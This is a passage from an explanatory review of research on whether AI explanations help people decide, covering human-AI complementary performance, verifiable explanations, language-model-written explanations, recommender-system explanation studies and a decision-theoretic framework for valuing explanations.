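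Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, since even a wrong diagnosis can come with accurate remarks about the image. When wrong advice came with a comparatively accurate written explanation, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. Text combined with a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, that is, when right advice had a good explanation or wrong advice a poor one. A poor explanation can evidently serve as a warning, but only if readers notice that it is poor. Written explanations alone did not improve accuracy even in these cases.

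The participants' preferences did not match these results. They liked the written explanations best and the heatmaps least, and judged the AI with heatmaps 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis so far, and covers research published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its size is sometimes misquoted in later papers. For example, Guo and colleagues call it a meta-analysis of 370 studies, roughly half of which provided an explanation. According to the published abstract, it includes 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The experiments come from 74 papers, and one experiment can contribute several effect sizes, one for each condition or measure. Of the 370 effect sizes, 142 (38%) involve an explanation.

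Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, a difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, which makes studies with different scales comparable. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. They compared people with AI to two baselines:

| Effect sizes | Number | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
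| With an explanation | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference on either measure. The results varied widely between experiments, and the rows with and without explanations draw partly on different tasks, models and participants. The comparison therefore cannot replace an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the same advice with or without an explanation. It is more credible because it agrees with experiments of that kind, such as those of Bansal and Alufaisan.

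Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered far more. The combination beat both by 0.46 on average when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

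Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed these same papers and found that the average for explanations was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. The second average is based on 24 effect sizes and is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Even a positive value would not show that the explanations were responsible. For example, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants outperformed the AI both with and without explanations.

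### Explanations that let people check the advice

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that explanations rarely help because most of them describe how the model arrived at its advice, whereas a person making a decision needs to know whether the advice is correct. They say an explanation can lead to complementary performance only to the extent that it makes verifying the answer easier than working it out.

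In their main example, an AI predicts that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person checking this unaided has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the advice when the path is valid and spend their effort on the remaining mazes, so they can benefit even if the AI is less accurate than they are. However, an invalid path does not prove that no valid one exists.

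Small changes to the task can remove the benefit. Suppose the question is which of three exits is closest, and the AI draws a path to the one it recommends. The person still has to find the shortest paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would.

The same explanation format can also allow verification in one task but not in another. A reader can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia article that says so. Highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to confirm that the review is positive, since the writer may go on to condemn the film. Many explanations in user studies are like the film review highlights. When a model is wrong for a plausible reason, its explanation gives people false reassurance, and when it is right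 for a bad reason, its explanation may lead them to reject a correct answer.

People who verify advice learn whether to accept it, but they don't learn the right answer when the advice is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two people who are 80% and 50% accurate alone. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but they can check its answers perfectly. They would accept all the right advice and reject all the wrong advice, yet one would reach 82% accuracy and the other 55%.

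To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation neither allowed verification nor led to complementary performance, and in five it did both. In the remaining three, people with AI achieved complementary performance, but they also did so with only the advice and a confidence score.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and some entries are open to dispute. One of the five successes is *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), which tested trivia experts and novices who answered questions with a computer as teammate. The computer showed its prediction with three kinds of explanation, which according to Bansal and colleagues included highlights linking the question to the evidence and related examples from the training data. A player might well be able to check an answer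 against such evidence. But Bansal and colleagues list the same study as one without complementary performance, because Feng and Boyd-Graber described the system as better than top trivia players and did not report its exact accuracy on the study's questions. Without that figure, readers can't easily tell whether players and computer together beat the computer alone.

Guo and colleagues object to the argument itself. They argue that how verifiable an explanation is matches how useful it is only when the explanation directly reveals the truth about the case. An explanation can also help indirectly, by changing how people use the case and their own knowledge. Their example is a summary of the model's accuracy that is the same for every case. The summary can't verify any individual answer, but if it shows that the model is unreliable, it can lead people to trust their own knowledge. Similarly,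 a heatmap centred on the reeds behind a bird does not reveal the species, but it gives a birdwatcher a reason to disregard the model's label and examine the bird instead.

Guo and colleagues support this with a mathematical result. An explanation is computed from the case and the prediction, so it gives no new information to an ideal reasoner with full access to both. It can help real people only because they overlook some of what the case contains. Part of the benefit may come from evidence that the explanation supplies directly, and verifiability concerns only this part. The rest may come from evidence in the case that the explanation helps people notice or understand.

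The two positions are closer than they sound. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by exposing a fatal flaw, for instance when a lung cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung, but they consider such cases rare. Verifiability is too strong as a strict requirement, since an explanation that exposes a flaw can be useful without settling what the right answer is. Still, most of the results up to 2023 fit the prediction that people will outperform the model only when explanations let them verify its answer.

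### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write fluent reasons for almost any answer, and recent studies have tested whether these reasons help people judge the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), they helped on LSAT questions. Participants received advice from a model that was 60% accurate. They scored 48.5% with only the prediction, 47.0% with the model's probabilities, 55.5% with explanations by experts, and 72.5% with explanations by a language model.

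Participants who saw the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of correct advice and recovered from 47.5% of incorrect advice. With the recovery rate replacing (1 − A0)·r, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725, the accuracy that *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports. Both rates were the highest of any group, so this gain did not come from greater compliance, though participants still failed to recover from more than half of the errors.

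This contrasts with the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations written by people did not help. A careful reader can check the reasons given for an answer to a logic question, so the newer explanations may have been easier to check. Alternatively, the language model may have been better at the questions than the model giving the advice, so its text could have contained evidence for the right answer that the advice lacked.

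Other results are less favourable. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers, some of them known to be wrong, against a reference document. The study compared giving them the full text, a search tool that retrieved relevant passages, and a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the retrieved passages than with the full text, and did about as well. They were also fast with the explanation, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this problem worse. Fok and Weld would expect passages to help more than explanations, because a retrieved passage is evidence people can check, while the explanation gives them a second verdict to trust.

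In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged a language model's guess between two possible answers. An exploratory analysis found that participants who also saw arguments written by the model were more accurate when the guess was wrong. However, there was no evidence that people who interacted with the model were more accurate than the model alone, which can happen when people catch some of its errors but also overturn its right answers.

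*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) deliberately tests people who know enough to follow an explanation but cannot verify the answer. The baseline group sees only the question and the answer. Other participants also see either an explanation generated afterwards to justify the answer or a two-sided one intended to make them more critical. The language model DeepSeek V3 wrote the justifications for answers given by another model, R1, so they cannot be R1's record of how it reached those answers. If these justifications make people trust wrong answers more, the cause must be how convincing they are, since participants cannot check them.

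### When the model is far more accurate than the participants

Complementary performance is an unsuitable goal when the model is rarely wrong. If a model is 99% accurate, participants can improve on it by at most one percentage point, and to beat it they would have to reject wrong advice at more than 99 times the rate at which they reject right advice. Their failure to beat such a model therefore shows little about the explanation.

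Over-reliance also becomes harder to interpret. Fok and Weld describe a person who is 60% accurate and an AI that is 99.999% accurate. When unsure, the person would be sensible to accept the AI's answer, but if that answer is wrong, the usual definition, which Fok and Weld call "outcome-graded", counts this as over-reliance. They propose a "strategy-graded" definition instead, where reliance is appropriate if people defer to whichever of the two is more likely to be right, given what they know at the time, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

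Researchers can still use the task to measure whether an explanation changes A1 and A0, provided the study includes enough wrong advice. If the model is 99% accurate and a session has 50 ordinary cases, participants would see an average of one error every two sessions. Researchers can add errors, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and then use the formula to estimate the effect at the model's real accuracy.

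Whether an explanation raises or lowers people's accuracy can depend on how accurate the model is. Suppose an explanation lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% and acceptance of right advice from 98% to 96%. With two classes and a model that is 70% accurate, this raises people's accuracy by 4.6 points. With a model that is 99% accurate, it lowers their accuracy by about 1.8 points, because there are so few errors to catch that people overturn more right answers than wrong ones. The explanation would then be worth having only if catching an error mattered about ten times as much as overturning a right answer, which could be true of a missed tumour. These estimates assume that people behave the same when errors are rare. This is doubtful, because people who see many errors in a study may become more suspicious than they would be in practice.

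A comparison with unaided people is also still informative when law or ethics requires a person to make the final decision. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, AI that was better than people alone improved their performance by 0.74 on average. In such cases, if the model is nearly always right, an explanation that makes people more willing to accept its advice will make their decisions more accurate, even if it doesn't help them notice the rare error.

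## Rating and choosing recommended items

In a recommendation task, the participant's opinion after trying the item takes the place of the true class. This opinion differs between participants, and researchers can't look it up in advance. They have to ask participants what they expect of the item, let them try it, and then ask what they think of it.

An explanation such as "This film stars your favourite actor" can then succeed or fail in several ways:

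- Effectiveness is how well the explanation lets users foresee their own opinion of the item after trying it.
- Persuasion is how far it raises the wish to take the item, whatever users later think of it.
- Satisfaction with the explanation is how much users like the explanation itself.

Suppose a viewer would rate a film 3 out of 7 from its title, 6 after reading an explanation about one of its actors, and 3 again after watching it. The explanation was persuasive because it raised the rating, but it was not effective because the viewer's forecast ended up three points too high. The viewer might still be satisfied with the explanation. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists persuasiveness, effectiveness and satisfaction among seven aims an explanation can have, and warns that pursuing one can harm another. It also notes that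 an explanation can help without describing how the system works. For example, "It is a funny comedy" can be a helpful explanation for a film that the system picked because similar users liked it.

### From wanting an item to liking it

Early research measured how persuasive explanations were. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, compared 21 ways of explaining a suggestion from the film site MovieLens and asked people how likely they would be to see the film. The most persuasive was a bar chart showing how users with similar tastes had rated the film, with ratings grouped into good, ok and bad. Mentioning a favourite actor or actress also had a strong effect, though responses varied widely. Displays of the system's confidence had no significant effect.

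These results show what makes people want to see a film, but not whether they would be glad they had seen it. The bar chart may also have succeeded partly because of the data. Tintarev and Masthoff (2008) noted in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* that MovieLens ratings tend to be positive, so a chart of them will usually make the film look good.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, added the later opinion. Their system recommended books, and their procedure had four steps:

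1. Participants saw an explanation of a recommended book and rated the book from 1 to 5 on that basis. They did this for each kind of explanation.
2. They examined the book by reading about it on Amazon, since reading the whole book would have taken too long.
3. They rated the book again.
4. The researchers subtracted the later rating from each first rating. A positive difference means that the explanation led the participant to overestimate the book.

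The neighbour explanation was a bar chart of similar users' ratings, like the one in Herlocker's study. The keyword explanation listed words in the book's description that matched the user's tastes. The influence explanation showed which of the user's own book ratings had contributed most to the recommendation. The study had 34 participants and covered 53 recommendations. After examining the books, participants gave them an average rating of 3.75.

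| Explanation | Average first rating | Average difference | Standard deviation of the differences | Correlation of first and later ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 4.49 | +0.74 | 1.21 | −0.02 |
| Keywords | 3.75 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| Influence | 3.75 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 0.23 |

The kind of chart that had best persuaded people to see a film made them overestimate books by about three quarters of a point, and people's first ratings with it had practically no relation to their later ones. Keywords did best, with the only statistically significant correlation between first and later ratings. That correlation was 0.34, so the first ratings accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the later ones.

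### Why an average difference of zero is not enough

The keyword and influence explanations both had an average difference of zero because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but individual forecasts were often wrong by a point or more.

Suppose a viewer rates three films 2, 4 and 3 after watching them. Before watching, an explanation had led the viewer to expect ratings of 4, 2 and 3. The differences between expected and actual ratings are +2, −2 and 0, so their mean is zero even though two of the three predictions were badly wrong. The table compares this explanation with two others for the same films.

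| Ratings expected from the explanation | Differences | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3 | +2, −2, 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 3, 3 | +1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| 4, 6, 5 | +2, +2, +2 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

An explanation that produces the forecasts in the top row has a perfect average but would lead the viewer to choose the worst film. The standard deviation shows the errors, and the correlation shows that the order is reversed. The middle row's forecasts have smaller errors, but they are the same for every film, so the viewer has no basis for choosing. The bottom row's forecasts are all two points too high, but the viewer would still pick the right film.

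An effective explanation therefore needs an average difference near zero, a small spread and a high correlation. Tintarev and Masthoff also average the absolute differences, so that positive and negative errors can't cancel. This average error is 1.33 for the top row, 0.67 for the middle row and 2 for the bottom row. The middle row has the lowest error even though it is uninformative, so this measure does not replace the correlation.

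### Explanations people like and explanations that help them

If people care about different things, an explanation that mentions what matters to each person ought to be more effective. Tintarev and Masthoff tested this in four experiments, the first of which they had published in 2008. Participants said which features of a film or camera mattered to them, such as actors, director or price. They then rated items from 1 to 7 before and after learning more about them, and also rated the explanations.

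One group saw generic information, such as whether a film was on a top-rated list or, for cameras, a bar chart of reviewers' ratings. A second group saw features of the item that were not tailored to them, and a third saw the features they had said mattered most. In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews instead of trying the item. In the fourth, they watched short films, such as a Wallace and Gromit cartoon.

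Each cell below gives the average forecast error (lower is better), then the average rating of the explanation (higher is better).

| Items and number of participants | Generic information | Features, not personalised | Features, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, reviews read (46) | 1.38; 2.38 | 1.14; 2.50 | 1.40; 3.09 |
| Films, reviews read (33) | excluded | 0.96; 2.72 | 1.33; 3.31 |
| Cameras, reviews read (47) | 1.77; 2.83 | 1.14; 2.38 | 1.88; 3.27 |
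| Short films, watched (48) | 1.09; 2.55 | 1.78; 3.51 | 1.69; 3.21 |

In all three experiments with reviews, people rated personalised explanations highest but predicted their own opinions less accurately with them than with ordinary lists of features. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only for cameras. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that personal details create stronger expectations, which make disappointment more likely. For example, a viewer who learns that a favourite actor appears in a film may expect to love it, then find that the actor has a minor role.

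When participants watched the films, generic information had a significantly smaller error than ordinary or personalised features. This is surprising, since participants learned only whether the film was among the top 50 short films on a website. Part of the reason is that participants could answer "no opinion", and the average error leaves these answers out. They gave this answer for 28.9% of films with generic information, against 7.0% with ordinary features and 11.4% with personalised ones. If each "no opinion" counted as an error of three points, generic information would still have the smallest error, at about 1.6 against 1.8 and 1.9. It would stop being best at about four points and would be worst at six, the largest possible error.

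Cautious answers also distort the measure. On a scale from 1 to 7, a forecast of 4 can be wrong by at most three points, while a forecast of 7 can be wrong by six. People with generic information forecast 4 more often, probably because they knew too little to predict anything more specific. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore recommend reporting the distribution of ratings and the share of people with no opinion along with the average error.

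In the same experiment, explanations of any kind also helped participants form opinions about the films, which is a reason to explain recommendations at all. Participants had no opinion on 35.6% of the films when they saw only the title, compared with 15.9% when they saw an explanation.

### Recommendations backed by friends

Social networks often explain a recommendation by naming friends who like the item. In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) tested whether such explanations predict what people will enjoy. Their 237 participants saw musicians they did not know, each with a picture and one of five explanations based on Facebook data, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the musician out. At least three days later, 175 of them came back and, with the explanations no longer shown, listened to three songs by each of a random selection of these musicians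 and rated them.

| Explanation | Likelihood of checking out the musician | Rating after listening |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen friend likes this | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends who like this | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of all users who like this | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| A close friend likes this | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| A close friend likes this, with the number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

Naming a close friend together with the number of friends was significantly more persuasive than naming a random friend or giving the number alone. After people listened, no significant differences remained. The correlation between a person's two ratings of the same musician was just 0.17.

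Participants' comments help to explain this. Many judged the friend's taste, and some ruled out a musician because of who liked that musician. A friend's endorsement could therefore attract or put off participants, depending on what they thought of that friend's taste, even if they didn't know how the music sounded.

The low correlation probably makes people look worse at forecasting than they are, because the two questions differed. Someone can expect to like a band but not intend to look it up. For the same reason, the higher ratings after listening don't show that people underestimated the music. Bilgic and Mooney's procedure avoids this problem by asking for the same kind of rating both times.

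### Steering a choice

A rating is only a step towards a decision, and a small change in it may not alter what someone picks. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) studied how 129 people chose films. Participants first went through up to 400 films, marking those they had seen and whether they liked them. A recommender system used these answers to rank the films they had not seen. In each of 12 rounds, participants imagined being offered a free rental while travelling and chose one of three films, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their ranking.

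Each explanation was four short remarks from reviews, such as "full of action" or "predictable". A balanced explanation had two favourable and two unfavourable remarks. The researchers biased one film's explanation for or against it by using three remarks of one kind and one of the other, or four of the same kind, and kept the explanations for the other two films balanced.

| Explanations shown | Chose the top-ranked film | Chose the middle film | Chose the lowest-ranked film |
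|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Balanced for all three films | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Negative for the top-ranked film | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Positive for the middle film | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Positive for the lowest-ranked film | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Negative for the lowest-ranked film | 50% | 29% | 21% |

Balog and colleagues stress that a positive bias made people choose the lowest-ranked film almost 19% more often. This is a relative increase, from 32% to 38% of choices, and it could be due to chance because the margins of error are 7 to 9 points. The middle film's increase with a positive explanation, from 28% to 42%, is harder to attribute to chance.

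The experiment shows that selective explanations can persuade people to choose a different film, but it can't show how much enjoyment they lost or gained by switching. Nobody watched any of the films, so a "worse" choice only means one that the recommender system ranked lower. That ranking was a rough guide at best. Without explanations, people chose the top-ranked film 43% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The remarks also came from real reviews. If a reviewer calls the top-ranked film predictable, a participant who hates predictable films may be right to choose another.

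### Explanations written by language models

Language models have made it easy to write a different explanation for every user. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites a review by Said, who found that users often favour such explanations, although the amount of detail can overwhelm them. Said also found that researchers lack suitable methods for evaluating these explanations. Several recent studies measure how people respond to the explanations, but this doesn't show whether they would like the recommended item.

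The largest of these is *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026). The language model GPT-4 Turbo recommended films to 759 people in the United States. One group got no explanation, another got a generic explanation of each film, and a third got an explanation that linked each film to others they had seen. The groups' average willingness to watch the films, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.61, 4.36 and 4.85 respectively. In an analysis that allowed for each participant rating up to ten films, the negative effect of generic explanations was no longer significant, but the positive effect of explanations that referred to viewing history still was.

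Feng and colleagues also measure "effectiveness", by participants' agreement with the statement "The text helps me to determine how well I will like this movie." Tintarev and Masthoff call this perceived effectiveness, and warn that it may overlap with satisfaction. In Feng and colleagues' study, people with no explanation averaged 5.32 on a combined score for effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness, almost the same as those with a generic explanation (5.34) or a personal one (5.44). These scores and interviews with 30 participants suggest that people may have been rating the recommendation as a whole.

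*From latent factors to language* (2025) similarly asked 326 participants to assess explanations for effectiveness, persuasion, trust, transparency and satisfaction, so its results concern perceived quality. In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), participants compared several explanations and strongly preferred those from the paper's proposed system. This preference measures satisfaction with the explanations. It is weak evidence that they help anyone choose, because Tintarev and Masthoff's participants preferred personalised explanations even though these misled them.

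*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) measures people's choices in two randomised studies. They test whether explanations that mention sustainability lead people to choose more sustainable items, in two domains that differ in how much people care about the decision. This is a test of persuasion, because the aim is to move choices in a particular direction. Finding out whether people were happy with what they chose would require a later rating.

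### When the first rating influences the second

Measuring effectiveness requires two ratings, and people may stick to what they said the first time. Suppose the later rating moves a share k of the way from the participant's real opinion towards the first rating. The recorded difference is then

(1 − k) × (first rating − real opinion).

If k is 0.5, an error of two points appears as an error of one, and every explanation looks more effective than it is. Comparing two explanations is still fair if k is the same for both, but a vivid explanation may fix the first rating more firmly in people's minds and so gain an unfair advantage.

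Sharma and Cosley reduced this risk by waiting several days and removing the explanation. Another precaution is to add a group that gives only the later rating, as Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018) did in *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies*, which tested ordinary item descriptions. Forty people received song recommendations showing the title, artist and album cover. Those who rated the songs from 1 to 5 both before and after listening raised their ratings by 0.59 on average. Those who rated them only after listening gave ratings that averaged 0.30 above the first group's initial ratings. The first group's final ratings were therefore higher than the second group's, though not significantly. They should have been lower if the low initial ratings had held them down.

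This comparison can still miss anchoring. If some people first rate a song too high and others too low, anchoring pulls their later ratings in opposite directions and leaves the average unchanged. Anchoring would also inflate the correlation between the two ratings, but researchers can't detect this with a group that rates only once, because it has no first ratings to correlate.

### Reading about an item in place of trying it

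Few researchers can get participants to read a whole book or use a camera for a month. Bilgic and Mooney had participants read Amazon pages instead, as did Tintarev and Masthoff in three of their four experiments. The later rating is then based on the item's description and reviews, so it may differ from the rating participants would give after trying the item itself.

Relying on reviews can also bias the comparison between explanations. Of the 370 reviews for the cameras in Tintarev and Masthoff's experiment, 326 gave four or five stars, so an explanation that raises expectations could look accurate only because the reviews are just as enthusiastic. When participants watched films instead of reading reviews, the ranking of the explanations changed, and generic information moved to first place. But the films were also different. They were short, and many were cartoons with unfamiliar actors,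 for which a personal note about the cast was of little use. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of watching the films from the effect of using different ones.

How well reading about an item substitutes for listening or watching seems to depend on the item and the text. In Loepp and colleagues' song experiment, people's average ratings before and after listening correlated at 0.39. In a second experiment, 40 people received recommendations of short films with descriptions by a newspaper critic. Ratings barely changed after watching, and the correlation was 0.60. Some participants said the critic's text had told them what to expect.

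Yet when participants who had picked a film beforehand could choose again after watching all three, 62% chose a different one. Some may have switched because they feared having to watch the same film again. Still, a description may be good enough to predict average ratings but not to identify the film a person will like best.

### Explanations that rightly put people off

If an explanation leads someone to rate a film 2 out of 7, and they would also rate it 2 after watching, the explanation is perfectly effective. Its persuasion is negative if the person would otherwise have wanted to see the film. In a study that measures only willingness to watch, it would be counted as a failure. One man interviewed by Feng and colleagues had no interest in the recommended films but said, "Felt like I understood the movies weren't for me." The explanations may have served him well, although his answers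 would have lowered the average willingness to watch.

Outside an experiment, people who reject an item never go on to rate it. Data from a shop or a streaming service would show how often explanations lead people to things they dislike, but not how often explanations steer them away from things they would have liked. Tintarev and Masthoff dealt with this by choosing items at random, so participants also saw films there was no reason to recommend to them. Some explanations warned participants that a film belonged to a genre they did not want to see.

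Discouraging explanations were easier to test with reviews than with real films. For ethical reasons, participants in the fourth experiment could skip any film they did not want to watch, and the researchers excluded three people who disliked the main genres. The fourth experiment therefore tested discouraging explanations the least, although its later ratings were the most realistic.

The average error also gives overestimates and underestimates equal weight, but Tintarev and Masthoff found in earlier work that people considered overestimates less helpful, particularly for expensive purchases. Underestimates are also harder for people to notice, because a buyer discovers that a camera is worse than the explanation suggested, while someone who passed over a good camera usually never finds out. To count the good items people miss, researchers have to let them try some of the items they would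 have turned down.

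## How much of an accuracy gain is due to the explanation

When people who see an explanation name the true class in 72% of cases, some of that accuracy comes from the model's label, some from what they already knew, and some from how easy the cases are. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025; revised version, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses a framework from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, to separate these sources.

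### The least and the most that anyone could score

In this framework a decision task has four parts:

- The states are the possible truths, such as "species A" and "species B".
- The actions are the answers or choices open to the person.
- The utility is a score for each combination of action and state. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average utility is simply accuracy.
- The prior is how probable each state is before anyone looks at the case.

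Suppose 60% of a set of sparrow photographs show species A and the rest show species B. Someone who never looks at the photographs can score 0.60, the prior baseline, by answering "A" every time.

The other extreme is an ideal agent who sees each photograph, knows exactly how often each species occurs with each visible pattern, and always gives the answer with the highest expected utility. Even this agent makes mistakes, because some birds sit in shadow or face away from the camera. If it scores 0.90, that is the benchmark, because nobody who has only the photographs can do better on average.

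Suppose that people who see the model's label score 0.66 without an explanation and 0.72 with one. Let x be the photograph and h the answer people give when they work alone. Let R be the ideal agent's expected score, with the information it sees written in brackets. Suppose also that the ideal agent could reach 0.63 if it saw only h.

| Value of the explanation | Definition | Sparrow example |
|---|---|---|
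| Theoretical | R(x) − prior baseline | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Human-complementary | R(h and x) − R(h) | 0.90 − 0.63 = 0.27 |
| Behavioural | people's score with the explanation − their score without it | 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06 |

The behavioural value is the effect that a user study measures, and the other two values help us judge how large it is. A gain of 0.06 is a fifth of the maximum possible gain from the photographs, which is 0.30. In a harder set with a benchmark of 0.68, a rise from 0.61 to 0.67 would also be a gain of 0.06, but it would be three quarters of the maximum possible gain of 0.08.

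The behavioural value can be negative if an explanation misleads people. It can also exceed the theoretical value. If people scored 0.50 without the explanation, which is worse than always answering "A", and 0.85 with it, the gain would be 0.35, larger than the theoretical value of 0.30.

The human-complementary value measures how much information adds to what people can already work out. In an example with house prices, Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculated that knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material would lower an ideal agent's average percentage error by 24.2 points if the agent otherwise knew only the general distribution of prices. If the agent started with a person's estimate of the price, the same facts would lower the error by only 9 points, because the estimate already contained much of the information.

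The name "theoretical value of an explanation" is slightly misleading. As Hullman notes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, the number is an upper bound that depends on the task and stays the same whichever explanation method researchers test. In the sparrow task, a random heatmap and an excellent one both have a theoretical value of 0.30. Researchers can use the number before a study to check whether any explanation could help much with the task.

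### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

The mathematical result behind Guo, Ustun and Hullman's reply to Fok and Weld is Proposition 1 in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. For an explanation e that some method computes from the features x and the prediction ŷ, it states that

R(x, ŷ and e) = R(x and ŷ).

For a given photograph and label, the method always produces the same heatmap, so an agent who has both could produce the heatmap too. Seeing it therefore does not change the agent's probability for each species, so the answer and the expected score stay the same. The formal proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that if one signal can be derived from another without further access to the truth, it cannot be worth more in any decision. By the same reasoning, the ideal agent does not need the model's label either, because the model derived it from the photograph.

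The conclusion that explanations can help only people who overlook something in the case depends on several assumptions:

- The explanation contains no outside information about the case. A language model that consults a patient's older records before it explains a diagnosis would break this assumption, and so would a method that had access to the true class.
- The agent sees everything the model used. If the model also had blood tests and the doctor sees only the X-ray, an explanation that mentions the blood tests is news to the doctor.
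- The agent knows the joint distribution, that is, how often each state occurs with each combination of features. No person knows this for photographs or essays.
- Thinking costs the agent nothing.

An explanation can include general knowledge without violating the first assumption. Many people choosing a meal would find "Avocados are a significant source of fat" useful, but the ideal agent already knows how avocados and fat are related. The proof assumes that the explanation method always gives the same output for the same input, but adding random noise would not make an explanation more informative.

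Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of people whom an explanation could help. Some perceive the features imprecisely and may find a short list of important ones easier to use than the whole case. Others understand the case but choose carelessly, and the explanation may help them judge whether the model is right, for instance by pointing to features they know to be irrelevant. People with no relevant knowledge cannot assess the prediction or the explanation, so they benefit only if the explanation directly conveys something about the truth, such as the probability that the model is correct.

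### Fake reviews and sentiment again

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the framework to the hotel review experiment by Lai and Tan and the sentiment tasks by Bansal and colleagues. Participants in both studies saw the model's label.

For the hotel reviews, they estimate accuracy gains of 0.10 from highlighted words, 0.08 from similar reviews and 0.07 from randomly highlighted words, with overlapping intervals. They call the highlights "LIME", a method that estimates each feature's influence on a single prediction, but according to their appendix, they recreated the highlights from the linear classifier's weights, as in the original experiment.

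The size of these gains depends on the comparison group. In Lai and Tan's experiment, accuracy was 7.8 points higher with similar reviews and 10.6 points higher with the heatmap than with the label alone, so the gains of 0.08 and 0.10 must be relative to that group. The next table compares the heatmap group's 72.5% with four groups from the same experiment. The score for random highlights is the label group's 61.9% plus the estimated gain of 0.07.

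| Comparison group | Accuracy | Heatmap group's advantage | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% | 21.4 points | The label and the heatmap |
| Label | 61.9% | 10.6 points | The heatmap, including the effect of seeing any highlights |
| Label and random highlights | about 69% | 3 to 4 points | Which words the heatmap marks |
| Label and a statement of the model's accuracy | 74.6% | −2.1 points | The heatmap against one sentence about the model |

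A paper could report any of these as the benefit of the heatmap. Under the framework's definition, the behavioural value is the 10.6 points in the second row, because the two groups differ only in whether they saw the explanation.

Half of the reviews were fake, so the prior baseline is 0.50. The benchmark must be at least 0.87, since the classifier reached that accuracy from the text alone and an ideal agent could do the same. The attainable gain was therefore at least 0.37, and the heatmap's gain of about 0.10 was at most 27% of that.

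The gains for sentiment were close to zero. The comparison group there saw the model's confidence as well as its label, which is a more demanding baseline.

Greater acceptance of the label could explain why the studies' results differ. In the hotel study, people who saw only the label were 25 points less accurate than the model, so they could gain a lot by deferring to it. In the beer task of Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the label and the confidence were already 5 points more accurate than the model, so always deferring to it would have made them less accurate.

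### Random highlights as a placebo

A medical trial gives the control group an inert pill because people can improve merely from being treated. Randomly highlighted words do the same job in a study of explanations. They look like an explanation, but the classifier played no part in choosing them. If they raise accuracy by 0.07 and the real highlights by 0.10, then

0.10 (total gain) = 0.07 (gain from any highlights) + 0.03 (gain from the choice of words).

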